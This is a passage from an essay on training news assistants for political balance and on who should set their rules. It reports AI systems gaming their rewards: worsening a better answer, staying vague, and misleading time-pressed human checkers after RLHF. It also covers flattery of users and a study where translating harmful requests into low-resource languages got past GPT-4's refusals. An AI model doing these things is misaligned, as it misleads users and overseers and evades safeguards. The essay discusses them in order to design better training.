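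R = (a + b)/2 − λ × |a − b|

where λ (lambda) sets how heavily a gap in quality counts against the model. The table compares four pairs of answers. In the last one, both answers are fluent and full of false claims, and the grader doesn't check facts.

| Pair of answers | Scores | Average | Gap | Reward if λ = 0.4 | If λ = 1 | If λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, slightly uneven | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
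| Detailed, with the better answer made worse | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both vague | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both persuasive but false | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first pair earns 0.85 − 0.1λ and the vague pair always earns 0.4, so the vague pair earns more once λ exceeds 4.5. This threshold falls as the gap between the detailed answers' scores widens. If the detailed answers had scored 0.9 and 0.5, the vague pair would earn more once λ exceeded 0.75. The incentive to be vague is therefore strongest on the subjects where the model's detailed answers are most uneven.

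Another problem starts at an even lower λ. Taking a point off the better answer lowers average quality by half a point and the penalty by λ points, so above λ = 0.5 the model can raise its reward by making its better answer worse. Below that it can't, and a modest penalty still has a strong effect. At λ = 0.4, improving the weaker answer raises the reward nine times as much as improving the stronger one by the same amount.

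No value of λ helps with the false pair, because there is no gap to penalise. Accuracy therefore needs its own score, and so does usefulness, since a vague answer can be perfectly accurate. Multiplying the two scores means that doing well on one can't make up for failing on the other. If the vague answers get 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for usefulness, each scores 0.2. If the false answers get 0.5 and 0.9, each scores 0.45. If the detailed answers both get 0.95 for accuracy, and get 0.9 and 0.8 for usefulness, the pair scores 0.77 with λ at 0.4, well above the other two pairs.

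The grader also has to judge each answer against the evidence available for that side. A grader that only counted the studies in each answer would train the model to leave out good studies from the better-supported side.

### What happened when researchers tried it

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of this general kind to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model. On some prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the model's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and gave the top balance score to an answer midway between them. The reward was this score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a useless answer earned nothing however balanced it was. On other prompts, the reward was the helpfulness score alone. The researchers explain that a model rewarded only for balance learns to hedge, while one rewarded only for helpfulness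 learns to adopt the prompt's slant.

Researchers tested the result by asking for praise and criticism of 50 pairs of political subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. GPT-5.5 graded the responses.

| Model | Consistent framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
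| Claude Opus 4.7 with even-handedness instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The training used only about 1,000 prompts, so cost is unlikely to stop a developer from doing the same. Qwen's score on Anthropic's public set of mirrored prompts also rose, from 82% to 98%. The last two rows suggest that standing instructions work less well than training. Anthropic's own instructions made Claude's framing more consistent but made its answers less helpful by about the same amount.

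The test isn't much like reading the news, though. One of its prompts asks how bad something is and adds "Don't hold back!", but a developer might reasonably want some caveats in the reply. Some of the pairs are also odd, such as empathy and logic, or Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, and fair accounts of two different things don't have to be equally favourable.

### Training the search

A fairly worded answer can still rely on one-sided sources, so developers also need to train how the model searches. Instructions may not be enough here either, since listing trusted sites in the prompt made only a modest difference in the Icelandic experiment.

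Some of the basic methods are several years old. *WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, open pages and save quotations, first by imitating people and then with a reward model based on human preferences. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those of the people it had imitated. But the researchers warned that such a reward encourages a model to pick references that raters find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. The model also tended to accept the assumptions in a question.

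In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick and colleagues trained a DeepMind model to back its answers with exact quotations. Raters judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions good and properly supported. The figure rose to 90% when the model could decline the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. Training should likewise reward a news assistant for saying that it found no adequate report, though less than for finding one.

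**To train a model to look for original and opposing reports**, the developer could save a fixed collection of pages about a past event for the model to search. The collection has to be fixed because the live web changes daily and the grader needs to know what the model could have found. For the rent cap, it might contain the city's figures, the neighbourhood site's article, the daily's interviews, the landlords' statement and three rewrites of that statement. The model would earn points for opening the city's figures and for running at least one search that could turn up evidence against its first result. It shouldn't earn points for the number of searches, or it will learn to make pointless ones.

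*Search-R1* (Jin et al., 2025) trained models to search by rewarding only a correct final answer. That works for a question whose answer can be checked, such as how many flats are on offer. Whether the cap is a good idea has no known correct answer, so the reward has to depend on the search itself.

**Weighing sources** is harder to score, but the developer can test it by changing one detail at a time. Two collections could be identical except that the small neighbourhood site has the original interviews in one and the national broadcaster has them in the other. The model should cite whichever outlet has the interviews. In another pair, the same study could come from a left-leaning institute or a right-leaning one, and the model should describe its methods with the same confidence. The model should also lose points if it presents the landlords' statement and its three rewrites as four independent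 reports.

A second model can check **citations** by comparing each sentence with the passage it cites. Suppose an answer makes eight factual claims and gives links for six of them, and five of the links support the claim. Then 83% of the links are good, but only 63% of the claims have support. If the developer rewards only the first figure, the model will drop links it is unsure of. Rewarding only the second lets the model do well by cutting every claim that is hard to source, including the important ones. The grader therefore also needs a list of facts that a good answer should include.

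Phan and colleagues gave their grader a list of manipulation techniques, including several about sources, such as calling one side's expert "respected" and the other's "partisan", or writing "critics say" without naming any. A grader can spot those in the text, but it can spot one-sided selection of sources only if it also sees the pages the model found and left out, so the developer should give it the full search record.

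### Rewarding answers that opponents both accept

A developer could avoid defining balance by asking people who disagree. Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, does roughly this. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and the system estimates each rating as

average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The last term accounts for people liking notes that suit their politics, and X decides whether to show a note mainly from the helpfulness term. Suppose 80 left-leaning raters all approve of a note and 20 right-leaning ones all reject it. Its plain average is 0.8. If the two groups have positions of −1 and +1, and everything else is zero, the formula gives it a helpfulness of 0.5 and attributes the rest to politics. A second note that 70% of each group approve of gets 0.7, so it ranks above the first despite its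 lower plain average.

In a field test on X described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), AI-written notes got more positive ratings than human-written ones from raters across the political spectrum. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes a further method called Supernotes. A model reads the existing notes, drafts several new ones, and picks the draft that a simulated jury of diverse raters is most likely to find helpful. Contributors rated these notes more helpful than the best human ones.

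The simulated jury learned from past ratings of notes, but the model that drafts Supernotes didn't. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training the note-writing model on the community's ratings too, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. It also suggests rewarding notes that try a new style or angle, which might stop the model from continually copying notes that did well before.

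Counterarguments could also help a model while it drafts an answer. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), people who used an AI's feedback improved their notes, as judged by both Democrats and Republicans. For Republican raters, the estimated benefit was larger when the AI had argued against the writer than when it had been supportive. Writers chose how much feedback to accept, so some of the benefit may reflect more careful writers accepting more of it. In training, a second model could argue against each draft answer, and the reward could depend on the revision.

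A model can win approval from both sides without covering the range of reasonable views. Bakker and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write statements that a group of people with different opinions would endorse, and participants preferred its statements to the best human-written ones more than 65% of the time. But a statement that everyone in a group can endorse usually leaves out what only some of them believe.

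When an answer covers a range of views, it would be better to ask supporters of each position whether it describes their view as they would. Suppose supporters of a large immigration cut score an answer 0.9, supporters of a cut in some visas and supporters of no change each score it 0.8, and supporters of an increase score it 0.2. The average of 0.675 looks acceptable even though the last group barely recognises its own position. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) trained models on the score of the least satisfied group instead of the average. With that reward, the model would gain most by fixing its account of the case for an increase.

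A developer shouldn't use any of these rewards without also checking answers for accuracy. Two parties may both dislike a true report about how they finance their campaigns, and an answer that left it out might please everyone.

### Training for truth can still produce a slant

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that training a model to be truthful may not make it politically fair. They trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements about subjects such as science and everyday facts, from which they removed the little political content they found. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

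In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. But the direction varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on climate and labour unions and right-leaning ones scoring higher on taxation and the death penalty.

The researchers tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones happened to use similar phrases by training a very simple model that looked only at short runs of words. Shared phrasing could explain the result for one dataset but not for the other three. Perhaps the models had already learned from ordinary web text that scientific language and some left-wing positions go together.

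Most of the statements were opinions, and a reward model that prefers one opinion about unions to another after studying science questions is probably picking up an association. The result therefore doesn't show that the truth leans left. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. Still, a developer should test a reward model on matched political statements before using it, even if nobody trained it on politics.

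If a model does lean politically, its developer needs a way to correct it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored items and used 89 of them in a reward with adjustable weights. They raised the weight on conservative arguments, lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, and trained three open models on the answers that scored highest. The models' answers moved to the right, even on topics left out of training. By changing the weights, the researchers could move models across a range about as wide as the differences between existing commercial and open models.

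This is more precise than collecting new human ratings and hoping they are less slanted. A developer could just as easily use the same weights to add a slant.

### Flattery

Users' ratings can push a model towards flattery, and this seems to have happened to GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model too agreeable, and withdrew it within days. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training that limited flattery.

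A good specification doesn't prevent this by itself. Claude's constitution discourages flattery, but when Gaebler and colleagues used the open model Gemma to rank answers in line with the constitution, the resulting reward slightly favoured it. They could see this because flattery was a separate item in the reward, with its own weight. After they penalised flattery, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

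Their grader detected flattery by removing the user's opinion from the prompt and checking whether the answer changed. Training could apply the same test to a news assistant. The model would lose points if it gave different facts in response to "I voted for the cap, is it working?" and "Is the cap working?"

### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn what a grader likes without getting better at the task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval of their answers about long passages and of their computer code. Afterwards, the models were no more accurate, but people with limited time to check accepted more of their wrong answers.

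A model trained to answer questions about news might learn to open with "there are several perspectives", cite an official-sounding body and close with a thoughtful question, because those features scored well. Phan and colleagues used one company's model as the grader in training and another's in testing, which makes it harder for a model to exploit one grader's quirks, though the two graders may share some. Journalists should therefore read a sample of the highest-scoring answers as well as the failures, because any answer that scored well without deserving to will be among the high scorers.

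### Other languages

Rules that a model learns mostly in English may be weaker in other languages. Yong and colleagues (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, and refusing to help with a crime is a different skill from reporting a strike fairly. But fairness probably carries over less well than refusal does, because it depends on wording. A neutral English term for a group of migrants may have no neutral equivalent in Hungarian.

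Translating the English examples would also carry over American or British disputes. People who follow a country's politics should write some of the examples, and speakers of the language should test the grader before anyone uses it for training. The developer can also ask the model the same question about an event in two languages and penalise factual differences between the answers, as long as accuracy is scored separately. Otherwise the model might settle on the English-language press's version even when local reporters got it right.

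### Side effects of correcting a slant

Askell and colleagues warn that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour can have broad effects on how it understands its own character. A model trained to add "others disagree" to every political sentence, for example, might become evasive about medicine too. They also argue that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

The measured side effects are mixed. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen on framing and helpfulness, not on opinions, but its choices between American policies also moved towards the centre. On a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7, Qwen went from −8.1 to −5.0. Some people would welcome this, but the researchers point out that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily what most people would agree on. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, giving more weight to helpfulness made some models more liberal.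 Some of the trained models also did worse than the originals on tests of general knowledge or following instructions.

The worst side effect would be factual errors. Giving the highest reward to an answer halfway between a left-leaning sample and a right-leaning one is reasonable for tone. But if the official count of last year's arrivals is 300,000, and one sample has that figure while the other has 900,000, the reward teaches the model to give the false figure of 600,000. The developer should check the facts first and reward balance only in what remains.

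## Who should decide the rules?

Someone has to decide which answers count as balanced and how heavily a grader penalises one-sidedness. Developers' staff currently make almost all of these decisions, but developers could share the decision-making with a government, the public or each user.

| Who decides | Best case | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It knows how the model works, can fix mistakes within hours, and can publish its rules for others to check | Its owner can change the rules to suit himself |
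| The state | It can force a reluctant company to act, and voters can replace it | Officials influence how the assistant reports on officials |
| The public | A representative group has no product to sell and no election to win | The organisers choose the questions, and a popular rule can still produce bad answers |
| The individual user | Nobody imposes a political outlook on anyone else | People lose a common set of facts, and most never change the default |

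### The company, and what happened to Grok

OpenAI argues that a public specification helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". If a developer has promised that its assistant will attribute disputed claims, and the assistant states as fact that a rent cap caused a shortage of flats, users can call this a fault and expect a correction. Without the promise, they could only say they disliked the answer. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the specification, and staff from many departments approve the final text. Outsiders can comment but can't block changes.

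Published rules protect less well when an assistant's owner wants different answers. On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish the instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for problems around the clock.

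Within two months, xAI was changing Grok's politics openly. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns (WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025). In early July, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025), and days later Grok praised Hitler.

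xAI apologised and blamed an update that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. But the programmer Simon Willison noticed that one of the instructions it blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. Anyone checking the published version would have missed it.

The New York Times tested Grok on 41 political questions under several versions of its instructions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that a business version without these instructions was more neutral. A few sentences of instructions can therefore shift an assistant's politics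 quickly, though not very precisely.

After the July incident, xAI removed the old code, published new instructions, and told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's or the company's stated views. But in September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed updates to other projects that month and none to Grok's published instructions since 18 November 2025. The company has released new versions of Grok since then, so the published instructions are probably out of date.

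Willison suggested that xAI publish each change automatically when it goes live. Auditors should also be able to confirm that the product uses the published text. An outside board could add some protection, but companies tend to keep control of the general rules. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn decisions about individual posts but can only advise on policy. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for hastily announcing major changes to its content rules.

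### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has used its power as a customer to influence the rules. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July, tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means being nonpartisan, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

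A company can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing its instructions, specification or test results. This requirement is the best part of the order because officials don't have to rule on the politics of each answer.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, explained how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for bias tests, such as pairs of political prompts, and ask about any changes made to satisfy foreign governments. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts little scrutiny.

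The guidance runs until December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, and agencies were still building on it in late 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued its own AI contract clause on 1 October. The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Four days later, the Pentagon issued guidance on both principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*), although OMB had only encouraged agencies to apply them to national security systems.

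None of this directly covers the assistants the public uses. Developers may still prefer to train one model for both markets, and the order added to the political pressure on them. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the White House's AI adviser had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology before the company published its scores. But Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, so the order can't have been the original reason for that training.

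### How a neutrality rule can become a political tool

The order's definition of neutrality is one-sided. Its only example of an "ideological dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

Suppose a user asks whether employers discriminate by race. Researchers have studied this by sending employers matching job applications under different names. An assistant that seeks the truth should report the findings, but an official could call that answer ideological. If the developer refused to change it, the developer could lose a federal contract and have to pay for removing its model.

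A good test of such a rule is to imagine the other party enforcing it. A future administration could keep the order but replace "DEI" with "Christian nationalism", and many of the order's current supporters would presumably object. OMB's version passes this test more easily because it restates the principle without naming an ideology. But someone still has to decide what violates it. EPIC, a privacy group, and its partners objected that a GSA draft used words such as "objectivity" without explaining how developers should measure them, which left the rule open to political misuse.

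Officials can also apply pressure without a specific rule. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had supposedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The attorney general suggested this might be consumer deception. The First Amendment would probably block a law requiring balanced answers, so contracts and threats like this one are likely to remain the main tools of American officials who want different answers.

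### China's content rules and Europe's media law

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require assistants offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not produce content that undermines state power or damages the country's image. The measures also call for accuracy and forbid discrimination, but the state decides what counts as accurate or discriminatory.

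A Chinese technical standard tests both what a model refuses and what it answers. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. In testing, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the permitted ones. So a developer can't meet the standard by making its model avoid politics, because the model also has to give acceptable answers.

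The American order is much milder because companies can turn down a federal contract and keep offering the same assistant to everyone else. But China's rules show how far a government can go once it decides what counts as a fair answer for the whole public.

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, largely avoids defining fair news. It protects editors and journalists' sources from interference, makes news outlets disclose their owners, and requires countries to assess how media mergers affect pluralism. A very large platform must normally give a news outlet its reasons and 24 hours to respond before suspending the outlet's content or making it less visible for breaking the platform's rules.

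The ownership rule would help an assistant tell users who is behind a source. The notice rule would help less, because it covers platforms but not search engines, and an assistant that never cites an outlet hasn't suspended that outlet. From May 2027, people will also have a right to change how devices such as smart televisions arrange programmes, but this right won't cover how an assistant chooses newspapers.

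It is safer for a government to regulate procedure than the content of answers. It can require developers to publish their instructions, record changes and admit auditors, as the Digital Services Act partly does for the largest services. Officials can enforce those duties without judging whether an answer about a rent cap is fair.

### Asking the public to write the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant or hateful, which left 275 statements. They removed a request for the AI to keep up with current events because training on a constitution couldn't achieve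 that.

Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores only 0.38, even though about three-quarters of all participants support it. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is 0.74, just above the effective cut-off of 0.723.

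The scoring gives a large minority something close to a veto, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite right to call the process a kind of majority rule. A small minority spread across both groups has no such protection.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. One of its principles favours "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", which sounds ideal for news but could lead to false balance on climate science. A proposal that AI should not be trained on DEI principles got too little support to be included, so these participants evidently had a different idea of impartiality from the one in Trump's order.

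Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well at language and maths, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But it seemed to decline questions about political opinions more often. This combination of stating facts firmly and offering few opinions is promising for a news assistant, although the models are old and nobody directly measured how well they followed their constitutions.

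The model had a political lean even though a representative group wrote its rules. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that both models answered opinion surveys slightly more like liberals than like conservatives. Anthropic also kept the final say over Claude's rules. According to the Claude 3 model card, published in 2024, the company added one principle from the exercise, about disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

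OpenAI tried a different method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying OpenAI's specification. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and postponed or rejected others.

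OpenAI points out that participants judged each answer separately and may not have considered wider effects such as mass political persuasion. Someone might reasonably like a persuasive answer but not want 15 million voters to receive it.

Looking for consensus also leaves out the hardest questions. Anthropic's participants split over whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, so the constitution included neither position. A news assistant needs guidance on this kind of dispute. Discussion may work better than voting alone. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University had 1,545 people in four countries discuss principles for chatbots in small groups, with briefing materials and access to experts.

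For news, a panel like this could compare several answers about the rent cap after hearing from tenants, landlords and local reporters. It could decide which views deserve space by default, but not factual questions such as how many flats are on offer. The developer should have to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date, because otherwise it could adopt the popular ones and ignore the expensive ones.

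### Letting users choose

In 2020 Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed "middleware", outside services that would filter a platform's content in whatever way each user preferred. Similarly, a newspaper, a trade union or a church could write rules for how an assistant chooses and presents news, and users could pick whose rules their assistant follows. No company or government would then set the rules for everybody.

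But many people stay with what they know. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues (2025), requiring American Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's market share by only about one percentage point. When the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep it. A choice screen for assistants might therefore change little unless people also try the alternatives. And if 95% of users never change an assistant's news settings, whoever sets the default still decides what nearly everyone sees.

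People who do choose may sort themselves by politics. Robertson and colleagues (2023) found that the news Americans chose to read was more partisan than the news Google's search results showed them. Suppose an assistant offers left-wing, centrist and right-wing editors, and a third of users pick each one. The country as a whole gets more pluralism, with three editors instead of one, but each person still hears from only one, probably one they already agree with.

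Some settings carry less of this risk. Users could add a local paper or a foreign broadcaster to the assistant's sources, or ask for more background. The assistant would still check the original evidence and report the main findings. It could also let users tap once to see the same story under someone else's settings, which a newspaper can't easily do. A landlord could then see what tenants are reading about the cap and where the two accounts differ.

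### What should change as an assistant's share grows

Every assistant that reports news should be accurate and correct its mistakes, however small its audience, because a false accusation hurts the person accused even if only a few thousand people read it. There is more reason to make the rules on political restraint and range of sources stricter as the audience grows, because they protect people who have nowhere else to look for news.

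A schedule could work like this:

| Share of adults who use the assistant for news each week | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|
| Any | Publish the specification and standing instructions; run a complaints route |
| 10% | Admit outside auditors; publish each outlet's share of citations |
| 30% | Take no political positions of its own; give notice of changes that affect news; accept appeals to an outside panel |
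| 50% | Let a citizens' panel review political defaults; require independent approval before an owner changes political instructions |

The exact percentages are untested judgements. Since all chatbots together reached 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey, few assistants, if any, would have passed the 10% line yet. The measure should be news use in each country and language. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users includes people who don't use an assistant for news, and could miss an assistant that dominates the news in a small country.

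A developer just below the 30% threshold might avoid measuring its audience properly, so someone else should run the surveys. Compliance costs could protect a dominant company from smaller rivals, which is a reason to keep the duties for small assistants light. A company needs time to set up audits and panels, so it should start preparing when its share is clearly heading for a threshold.

Competition among several assistants might reduce the effect of slant on an election more than rules for a single assistant would. Suppose again that 15 million people use one assistant before an election, and its two-point slant shifts 300,000 votes. A rule that halves the slant reduces the shift to 150,000. With five equally popular assistants whose two-point slants are independent, the typical net shift is about 134,000, slightly less than under the rule. But if half of each slant comes from training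 text and search results that all five use, the typical shift is about 164,000. Applying the rule to all five would reduce that to about 82,000.

Competition protects people better against a sudden change by an owner. One night in May 2025, someone rewrote Grok's instructions. If that happened to an assistant that most of the country uses, most people could get the new version before anyone noticed. With five equally popular assistants, a change to one would affect only a fifth of users, and people could learn about it from the other four. The five would need separate owners and models, because five brands running on one company's model could all change at once.
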